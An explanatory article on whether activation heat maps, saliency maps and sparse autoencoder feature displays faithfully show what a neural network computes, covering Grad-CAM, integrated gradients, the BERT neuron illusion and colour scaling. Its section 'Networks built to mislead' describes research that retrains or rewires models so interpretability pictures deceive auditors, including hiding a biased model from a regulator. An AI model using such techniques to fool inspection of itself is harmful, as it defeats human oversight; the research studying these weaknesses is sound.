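# Can saliency maps and heat maps of neuron activity be trusted as explanations of what a model computes?

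## What heat maps of neurons show, and three claims they are used to support

A heat map of a neural network uses colour to show numbers that the network computed while processing an input, or that a researcher computed afterwards about the network. Bright or warm colours usually stand for high values. Researchers lay these maps over photographs, shade the words of a text with them, or draw them as grids with one cell for each component of the network. Heat maps are appealing because an image classifier or language model turns every input into a very large set of unlabelled intermediate numbers, and colour lets a person see at a glance where the large ones are.

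The term "heat map" covers two kinds of picture. An activation map shows how strongly one component of the network responds at each position of the input. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, shows an estimate of how much each part of the input matters to the network's output. Much of the difficulty in interpreting them is that both can show the same red patch over a dog's head, although they come from different calculations and support different conclusions.

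### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list. A neuron is the component that produces one number on that list, called the neuron's activation for that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example in which the previous layer has produced 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron multiplies these by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero. Once training has set the weights, only the activations change from input to input.

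Most of the image examples here use convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights (a filter) to every patch of the previous layer. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, evaluates each neuron hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations, and researchers call the filter and its grid together a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some people use "neuron" for the entire channel and others for one position in its grid. "Unit" covers any component whose activity someone can display, whether a neuron, a channel or one of the sparse autoencoder features described below.

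### How people make an activation map

To make a heat map for an image, a researcher runs the image through the network up to a chosen layer and takes the grid of activations from one channel. Software colours each value, enlarges the coloured grid to the size of the image and lays it on top, half transparent.

In the last convolutional layers of VGG and AlexNet, two standard image classifiers of the 2010s, the grid measures only 14 by 14, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues note in *Grad-CAM* (2016). When this grid is enlarged to fit a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software commonly smooths the steps between cells, so the soft outline that seems to follow an object comes from the smoothing and is not evidence about the network.

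A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has one activation per token. A unit's heat map shows the text with each token's background shaded, and a deeper shade means a higher activation.

What these text maps display is often something other than a neuron, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get cleaner units they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few active "features" out of many:

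$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations in one layer, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this input. The autoencoder computes $f_i$ with a weighted sum followed by ReLU, much as a neuron computes its output. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so most features stay at zero on most tokens. From a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model, Bricken and colleagues extracted sets of between 512 and 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses the same approach at several places inside a language model.

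A feature map of this kind shades each token by $f_i$, a number that the autoencoder computes and the original model does not. The autoencoder also learns only from activations, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the training text that is irrelevant to what the network does, as Bricken and colleagues point out.

### Saliency maps: the gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel or token mattered to one of the model's outputs, such as its score for "beagle". A channel's activation map is the same for every class the researcher might ask about, but a saliency map for "beagle" should differ from one for "tennis ball". Some methods fail to show such differences. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph and found that two popular variants of the gradient method, guided backpropagation and deconvolution,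 gave nearly identical pictures for both animals.

The gradient itself is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a map as follows:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

$S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I$ is the image, and $k$ runs over the red, green and blue values of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The rationale is that, close to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels, with the gradient supplying the weights. Because the formula takes absolute values, the map doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the score if brightened from pixels that would lower it. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most, which doesn't explain how the score came to be high.

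Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the gap with a one-line network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 when $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only input there is. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a neutral input, such as a black image) to the actual input $x$:

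$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-line network, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the input, 2, gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the values for all inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline. This property is called completeness.

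Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the parts of the input. An input with $d$ parts needs $d$ scores, but there is only one prediction to match them against, so infinitely many sets of scores fit, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates a result from the original work on integrated gradients, that any other path from baseline to input also gives scores with the right sum. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while Shapley-Shubik, a rival method from economics, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, grant that it seems "somewhat subjective"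 to prefer one answer.

Grad-CAM is a saliency map assembled out of activation maps, which makes it easy to mistake for one. It takes the grids $A^k$ of all channels in a layer, usually the last convolutional one, gives each channel a weight, and adds the weighted grids together:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

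The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the channel, averaged over the $Z$ cells of its grid. The final ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted regions that count in favour of the class, and their maps located objects less well without it. As a result, a Grad-CAM picture doesn't show which regions counted against the class. The picture is also coarse because its resolution is limited to the 14 by 14 grid.

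### One channel on a dog's ear

Suppose that a channel in the middle of an image classifier lights up on a dog's ear, in a photograph that the classifier labels "beagle". Someone publishes the activation map. A reader may take it as support for any of the following:

- The unit responds here: the channel's activation is high at the ear in this photograph.
- The unit represents a certain concept: the channel is a dog-ear detector.
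- The model uses the unit to produce this output: the label "beagle" depends in part on the channel's activity.

A caption like "the ear neuron that the model uses to recognise beagles" makes all three claims, but the map is direct evidence only that the unit responds in the highlighted region.

Even that statement needs some care over the word "here". The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can influence its activation, and in deep layers it is far bigger than the patch that lights up. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give a rule for its width:

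$$R_k = R_{k-1} + (f_k - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} s_i, \qquad R_0 = 1$$

where $f_k$ is the width of the filter in layer $k$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the step by which the filter moves in layer $i$. (They call this quantity the effective receptive field, keep "receptive field" for a unit's connections to the layer just below, and remark that people in computer vision sometimes confuse the two.) For a network that estimates human poses, they get a width of 9 pixels after the first layer, 60 after the fifth and 400 after the eleventh. The strides in that network multiply to 8. An overlay would therefore paint one cell of the last grid as a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, although the value in the cell can depend on a region of 400 by 400. So the channel in the beagle photograph may be bright at the ear because of the ear, or because an ear sits next to a muzzle. Covering the rest of the dog and measuring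 the activation again would help to tell which.

The claim that a channel detects dog ears is about every photograph, so a single heat map cannot establish it. Supporting the claim requires showing that the concept is usually present when the unit is active, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity, and that the unit is usually active when the concept is present, which they call sensitivity. They measured both for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. A shaded token in this feature's map is therefore good evidence of Arabic script only if the shading is strong. The feature was also not fully sensitive to Arabic script. It was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", where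 a different Arabic feature was active instead, and when the tokeniser split one Arabic character into several tokens, the feature typically responded only to the last of them.

For the ear channel, the equivalent work would mean testing it on photographs of cats' ears, folded brown leather, and beagles with their ears out of frame. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out seven kinds of evidence, using units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Four concern what excites the unit: images optimised to excite it, the dataset photographs that excite it most, artificial drawings, and rotated versions of real examples. The other three concern the weights: how earlier units produce the response, which later units use it, and whether weights set by hand can reproduce it. Even with all seven, they allow that the unit might occasionally fire for something else. Another neuron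 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and anyone who saw its map only on photographs of cats would take it for a cat detector.

### What drives a unit, and what the unit drives

The claim that the model uses the channel is about the unit's output side, called its projective field. Le and Borji define a neuron's projective field as the set of neurons to which it sends its output, citing Lehky and Sejnowski's *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988) for the term. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a unit's effect on the network's output, which is the sense that matters for the beagle.

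An activation map cannot show this effect because, in a network that runs in one direction from input to output, a unit's activation depends only on the input and the weights up to that unit's layer. Changing every weight after that layer could make the classifier label the beagle a teapot, but the activation map would stay exactly the same.

An activation map shows how active a channel is, but not whether that activity raises or lowers the model's output. Suppose the channel's activation at the ear is 5, and raising it by 1 would add 0.3 to the score for "beagle", subtract 0.4 from the score for "tabby cat" and leave "tennis ball" unchanged. Activation multiplied by gradient, a common estimate of a unit's contribution to a chosen output, is then 1.5 for "beagle", −2 for "tabby cat" and 0 for "tennis ball", while the activation map is the same for all three. Melander and colleagues note that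 this product is prone to noise and mostly use integrated gradients instead, applied to units inside the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, they found that contributions covered less of the image than activations did, so much of the area with high activation contributes little to the prediction.

A contribution computed from gradients is still an estimate. Ablation, which means removing a unit's activity and measuring what changes, gives stronger evidence. Feucht and Bau report that a scene classifier lost 9 to 10% of its accuracy on "ski resort" when researchers removed a single "snow" unit. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues tested separately what activates the feature and how the model's predictions change without it. The beagle caption needs an ablation test on this particular photograph, because a channel that matters for photographs of beagles on average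 may have had no effect here.

Captions often go further and present the ear channel as part of a circuit, a set of connected units that together carry out a computation. Olah and colleagues traced one such circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1. Units for left-facing heads and units for right-facing heads form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, and later units respond to both. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes an automatic way of finding circuits in image classifiers by assessing the connectivity between neurons. Activation maps do not show these connections. In their paper on *SUMMIT*, a system for visualising image classifiers, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) argue that even a correct list of the most important neurons does not settle how a model reached its prediction, because it omits the relationships between them. An ear channel and a head channel may both be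 bright in the same photograph because both respond to the same dog, even if there is no substantial connection between them.

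## Choosing which inputs and units to display

Anyone who publishes a heat map of a unit has chosen that unit from thousands or millions, and has also chosen which inputs to show it on. Both choices affect the pattern a reader will find, and a reader who has only the finished picture can't undo them.

Researchers usually choose the inputs by running a whole dataset through the model, recording the unit's activation on every input, and displaying the ten or so with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. Someone then names the unit after what these examples have in common. For the ear channel in the beagle photograph, the top ten might all be spaniels, and the name might be "floppy ear".

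Sorting inputs requires one number per input, but a convolutional channel produces a grid of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) adds up the squares of the values in the grid. Taking the highest value instead can rank photographs differently. For example, a photograph whose grid has one 5 and zeros elsewhere scores 25 under the sum of squares, while a photograph whose grid has 100 ones and zeros elsewhere scores 100. The second photograph ranks higher under the sum of squares, but the first ranks higher by maximum value.

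With text, the examples are short excerpts around the token where the unit is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens of ordinary text and extracted each token where a feature was active, along with the ten tokens before and after it. Language models now do most of the naming. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes how researchers first had a language model summarise the top-activating examples of single neurons, then applied the method to sparse autoencoder features, and have since scaled it up to millions of them. Sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far more than the hundred or so that studies typically inspect by hand, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *DECODE*.

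### What the top ten leave out

If a feature is active on 1% of the tokens in a sample of 2 million, that is 20,000 tokens. A display of the ten strongest activations shows one in 2,000 of them. The others may fit the feature's name much less well, as happened with the weak activations of the Arabic feature. Some units also respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

A list of the ten inputs that most activate a unit also leaves out inputs that fit the unit's name but don't activate it. If the ear channel doesn't respond to terriers' ears, ten pictures of spaniels won't show this. And the examples come only from the dataset the researcher used, which may lack the inputs that would show the name to be wrong.

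The choice of units can also leave out much of what a model computes, because the units that get into figures are the ones with tidy patterns. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes fifteen sparse autoencoder features that respond selectively to names. Together they account for 30.7% of the variance in the model's activations, and the ten most selective account for 21.2%. The ten features most active on each input account for 84%. Although variance is not the same as importance to the output, clean heat maps of all fifteen name features would leave out more than two thirds of the variance, most of it spread over hundreds of features that nobody has interpreted.

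Some problems don't show up in any display of a single unit. Kim and colleagues describe a failure called incoherent splitting, in which two features divide one concept with no sensible boundary. For example, two features might each respond to an arbitrary share of mathematical terms. Each looks like a clean "mathematics" feature on its own, and a researcher has to compare their examples to notice that neither covers the whole subject.

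### Neuron 221 in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration that the ten inputs that most activate a neuron can mislead. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding). The researchers treated each position in the final layer's list as a neuron.

Each of three datasets, viewed alone, would have supported a different, confident name for neuron 221, even though the model was unchanged. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash, Tears for Fears and others, suggesting that the neuron has to do with song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event,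 such as Everton football club entering talks about a new stadium, or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of online novels, the top sentences were about characters pulling things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

To find out how common this was, the team added a fourth corpus, a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences, which brought the total to 624,712. They chose neurons and directions at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most. A random direction is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a meaning in the model. As a baseline, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators noted whether at least three sentences in each set shared a pattern. They knew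 which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators were clearly seeing real patterns in the top-activating sentences. They rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, and when they did, it covered about five of the ten, compared with nearly seven for neurons and for random directions. But because random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, did as well as individual neurons, a nameable pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role in BERT.

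The patterns also changed with the corpus. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

The samples are small. Twenty out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 93%, so the study can't show that neurons and random directions are exactly equal. The counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25, which suggests that the annotators saw few neurons in all four corpora, so the average of 2.5 is rough too. But the gap between top-activating and random sentences is much too wide to be due to the small samples.

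### Why the pattern changed with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes that work together. One is that each corpus covers a different, narrow part of English. A simple classifier could very accurately identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding alone, so the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of the embedding space. A neuron's activation is only one of 768 coordinates, so two sentences can match on it and differ on the other 767. The question about Clapton and the sentence about Everton can both activate neuron 221 strongly while lying far apart in the space. The size of the activation often doesn't show which interpretation is right. When the team compared each neuron's top ten sentences between every pair of corpora, the activation ranges overlapped in 38% of cases.

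That explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there are patterns at all. The paper attributes them to BERT placing sentences with similar meanings close together. The sentences at the far edge of a corpus in any direction tend to be close to each other, so they tend to share a topic, even if moving in that direction elsewhere doesn't bring in more of that topic. This would also explain why random directions show patterns.

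The team compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. If the top ten are just a cluster of neighbours, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The overlap was higher for directions with a pattern, as predicted, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But both averages are low, so local clustering may be only part of the explanation.

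The remaining cause is the annotators, who saw patterns at very different rates. One of them recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

The illusion persisted when the team removed the 1% of Quora sentences that lie farthest from the rest, and again when they removed the farthest 10%. This check matters because a few odd sentences reach the top for many neurons at once. The farthest 1% take up 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric is in the top ten of 56 neurons.

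Some of BERT's neurons may still have stable meanings. The team sorted the sentences of each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. Within BookCorpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 27% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora, though that is still far more than chance would produce. A few neurons therefore track the same word in all four corpora, many more do so only within one, and a researcher can't tell which kind they have found from the top ten sentences of a single corpus.

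### Do sparse autoencoder features have the same problem?

The BERT study is now dated. It used one embedding per sentence, from the last layer of a model released in 2018, and examined earlier layers only informally. Most current work on language models displays sparse autoencoder features, which respond to single tokens and are inactive most of the time. These features might avoid the problem the study found, since training pushes each one towards a narrow role.

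van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran a test that bears on this. They took features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four corpora: the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. For about 250 features at a time, one language model described the feature from its activating examples, and another scored the description, for instance by using it to predict where the feature would be active. Then they changed the corpus, or merely drew a new random sample from the same corpus, and repeated the process.

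The average scores barely changed, but the scores of individual features did. When the corpus changed, the share of variation in scores that reflected lasting differences between features was between 0.02 and 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. Anything below 0.5 is poor by the paper's standard. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features from one random draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as two random picks would, or less. A figure showing the ten "most interpretable" features may therefore show features that ranked highest by chance.

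Some change between corpora is to be expected, since a feature for legal language has little to respond to in computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore give more weight to the comparison between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a weaker explanation for the change. Even there, the overlap of the top ten on one scoring method was only 0.68 times what chance would give.

This differs from the BERT illusion in at least one way. The descriptions stayed similar when the corpus changed, whereas neuron 221 got an entirely new description with each new corpus. But automatic measures of wording and meaning produced this result, and they may rate two short descriptions as close even if the descriptions name different patterns. In a full repeat of the 2021 experiment, people would compare the patterns without knowing which sets were random.

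*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence, though from only one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, which it follows from one dataset to another. Given only a short summary of the feature, GPT-5 predicted its activation on 24 held-out examples, and the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67. Of these examples, 16 were spread over the activation range and 8 came from the top. One feature can't represent the rest, but the summary did hold up on examples other than those that activated the feature most strongly.

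Tian and colleagues looked for inputs that a top-ten list leaves out because they fit the pattern but don't activate the feature. They gave a language model 15 activating excerpts per feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They didn't give the model a written description of the feature, because a bad description could also have caused failures. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that an automatic test had rated highly interpretable, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

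To check that the new texts were really of the same kind, the team showed people 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed in with genuine examples and texts for unrelated features. People judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, so the failures seem to be due to the features rather than the texts. Failures were also more common in larger autoencoders. Average success ranged from 92 to 94% with 65,000 features, and from 85 to 87% with a million. The true figures could be worse, because the method only works for features that are fairly common and respond to short excerpts. In the million-feature autoencoder that supplied the 1,347, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features qualified.

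In other cases the feature's name is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page of examples for each feature. The site described one feature as responding to instructions for web development, but texts written to match that description didn't activate it at all. It responded instead to material on Dart, a programming language. The other feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases show how a name can fit every example on display and still be far too broad. The authors picked them to demonstrate their own method, so the cases don't indicate how common such errors are.

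### Networks built to mislead

The misleading pictures discussed so far were accidental. Several groups of researchers have also produced them on purpose, and their results show how poorly a picture of a unit can reflect what the unit does.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studies feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to maximise a unit's activation. Researchers often show these images next to the photographs that activate the unit most, or instead of them.

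To fool this method, the team added what they call a fooling circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose the network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The team trained an extra unit, E, to output 1 when the input is a natural photograph and 0 when it is a synthetic image. That is an easy task, since synthetic images don't look like photographs at any stage of their making, and E got it right 99.49% of the time. Three further units combine the signals:

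$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

Here $k$ is a number larger than D or F ever reaches, say 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1, B is ReLU(0 − 100) = 0 and C is ReLU(8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A outputs 8, the same as the feather unit. For a photograph of a doughnut, B and C are both 0, so A is 0 too. But when software synthesises an image to maximise A, E is 0. C is then 0 and B equals D, so the software can raise A only by drawing a doughnut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs.

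The team then used this method to give every unit in the last layer the image of some other unit. With a small change to the circuit, they could make units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they added components that stay at zero on natural photographs and switch on only for the unusually strong activations that synthetic images cause. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same synthetic image, and accuracy didn't change.

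*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) points out that someone who inspects the architecture would notice parts like these, but it also presents a way to get a similar effect by retraining the existing weights. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that such an attack may rarely be plausible. They use it to ask whether ordinary networks process synthetic images and photographs through the same units. In an unmodified InceptionV1, they compared the activations that photographs of a class cause with those that the synthetic image for the same class causes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, these activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they grew more alike only in the last third.

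Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass this check automatically, because the network processes them like any other natural images. This is a good reason to prefer them to synthetic images, but it doesn't make them reliable. Geirhos and colleagues note that their method for ResNet-50 could also be set to switch on for the strongest 5% of natural inputs, which would change the top examples and leave the other 95% unchanged.

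Nanfack and colleagues had already changed AlexNet's top-activating photographs by retraining it to keep its predictions the same while lowering each channel's response to its original top images. In the last convolutional layer, photographs of other things replaced nearly all of the top images they display, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, they brought goldfish into the top ten of many channels, and in some channels goldfish filled all ten places. The channels' overall rankings of images stayed fairly similar, so the display changed far more than the behaviour. They also checked whether each channel's old role had moved to a neighbouring channel and found little sign of it, though they acknowledge that their measures may be imperfect.

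The synthetic images for these channels hardly changed. One channel's synthetic image still suggested cats when most of its top photographs were of goldfish. It therefore helps to show both kinds of picture, so that readers can treat a conflict between them as a warning. The pictures could still mislead when they agree, because someone could manipulate both.

Nanfack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to get a biased model past a regulator. They retrained a model to make the images that most strongly activate its units look more balanced between men and women, while the bias in its predictions stayed almost the same. This manipulation is a greater risk for outside auditors than for people who examine only their own models.

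Such tricks are possible for a mathematical reason. Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 can both have a minimum of 0 at the left end and a maximum of 1 at the right end but differ in between. One might stay at 0 until the midpoint and then climb to 1, while the other climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess ½ at the midpoint. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general. Without strong extra knowledge about a unit, its extremes don't even guarantee a correct guess about whether its response to a new input will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. They add that the argument extends to a unit's top five or ten examples. The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may well be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues advise using such pictures to form hypotheses about a unit,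 not to confirm them.

### Better samples and what they cost

Based on their study, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis on several datasets. This requires more computing and labelling, and the researcher must decide what to conclude when the datasets disagree. The unit may be specialised, its name may be wrong, or the sample may be noisy. Including two similar corpora as well as a different one helps, because specialisation can't easily explain a disagreement between two collections of general web text.

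Within one dataset, a researcher can show examples from the whole range of activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as typical of current automated pipelines, in which the language model that writes the description gets documents from across the feature's activation distribution. Sampling evenly from everything the unit responds to would mostly return weak activations, so some weighting is necessary. Tian and colleagues used the ten strongest examples plus five chosen at random with a preference for high activation. A mixed sample is harder to label, and a description that covers it will look less impressive than one written for the top ten alone. But it should make manipulation harder to hide if the attack has changed only the strongest responses.

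Random directions and random sets of inputs serve as controls. They take as much labelling as the units themselves, and the labellers must not know which is which. Random sets of inputs show how often people find a pattern in anything. Random directions show whether units are any easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of units, which in BERT they were not. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights offer a related comparison.

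The simplest safeguard when choosing units is to settle the choice before looking at any examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released by Anthropic in 2024, compared randomly selected sparse autoencoder features with randomly selected neurons and found the features more interpretable on average. That kind of conclusion requires random selection. If 80 out of 100 randomly chosen features have a clear pattern, the share in the whole autoencoder is probably between about 71% and 87%, even if the hundred are less than 1% of the total. If the researcher chose the hundred because they looked tidy, the 80% can't be used to estimate that share. A random sample does contain many dull or baffling units, and it will usually miss a rare feature that someone has good reason to care about. Searching for such a feature is reasonable as long as the caption explains how the researcher searched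 and how many candidates they passed over.

Researchers can also test a feature's name on inputs that weren't used to choose it. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations for a feature, test them on the autoencoder and revise them, partly because one-pass descriptions tend to miss features that respond to several distinct patterns. This takes many more model calls per feature than a single summary, and a language model still makes the final judgement. Kim and colleagues instead collect explanations from three language models and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, although they acknowledge that the models may share the same biases. Their system then flags the features that most need human review, and a person compares the explanations with the activating examples.

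## Setting the colour scale

After a researcher chooses a unit and an input, plotting software converts each resulting number to a colour. The software has default settings for this, so people can publish a heat map without thinking about its scale. The defaults can make two very different units look the same, or let one extreme value turn the rest of the map black.

The conversion usually takes two steps. Normalisation rescales the numbers so that they run from 0 to 1, and a colour map then assigns a colour to each position in that range. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe the rescaling with a function that has two limits, $p_0$ and $p_1$. A value $v$ becomes

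$$c(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \le p_0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{v - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_0 < v < p_1 \\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } v \ge p_1 \end{cases}$$

Values beyond the limits $p_0$ and $p_1$ get the same colour as the nearer limit, which is known as clipping. Readers can see only the differences that fall between the limits. Moving the limits closer together shows more detail between them and hides more outside them.

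### One range per map, per unit or for all units

A common default sets $p_0$ to the lowest value in the map and $p_1$ to the highest. Suppose unit A has activations of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 on four tokens, and unit B has 0, 1, 2 and 4. If each unit is scaled by its own range, both display as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the two maps are identical although B's activations are 100 times as high. On a shared scale from 0 to 4, B's map doesn't change, but A displays as 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, which looks blank.

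The same thing happens when one unit processes different inputs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which presents a way of exaggerating whatever a unit responds to in a photograph, gives the example of a picture full of bananas. Scaling by the map's own range makes the weaker banana regions look unimportant, even if the unit responds strongly to all of them. In a picture with no bananas, the same scaling amplifies any slight response, so the two maps can look alike.

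In text, scaling colours to each excerpt's own maximum can make weak evidence look strong. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, for instance, reliably indicated Arabic script only when its activation was high. If its highest activation in an excerpt is only 0.3, the token with that activation still gets the deepest shade.

*Feature Accentuation* proposes pooling the values from the maps of many natural images and setting the limits $p_0$ and $p_1$ at two chosen percentiles of the pool. A photograph's map can then be bright everywhere or nowhere. The limits depend on which images are in the set. For example, a banana channel's 99th percentile will be much higher in a collection of fruit photographs than in a general one, so the map for the same picture of a banana will look dimmer. Scaling a map by its own range is still reasonable if the aim is only to show where in an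 image the response is strongest, as long as the caption gives the highest value.

Even on a shared colour scale, the sizes of activations aren't directly comparable between units. In a network with ReLU, dividing a unit's incoming weights and constant offset by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 makes its activations 100 times smaller but leaves the network's output unchanged. So unit A's low activations don't show that it matters less than unit B.

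A shared colour scale suits maps of several units' contributions to one output, where a contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to it. If a unit's activation becomes 100 times smaller and its outgoing weights become 100 times larger to compensate, the gradient also becomes 100 times larger, so the contribution doesn't change. The activation does change, so for activation maps it is usually more informative to give each unit its own scale, computed over many inputs.

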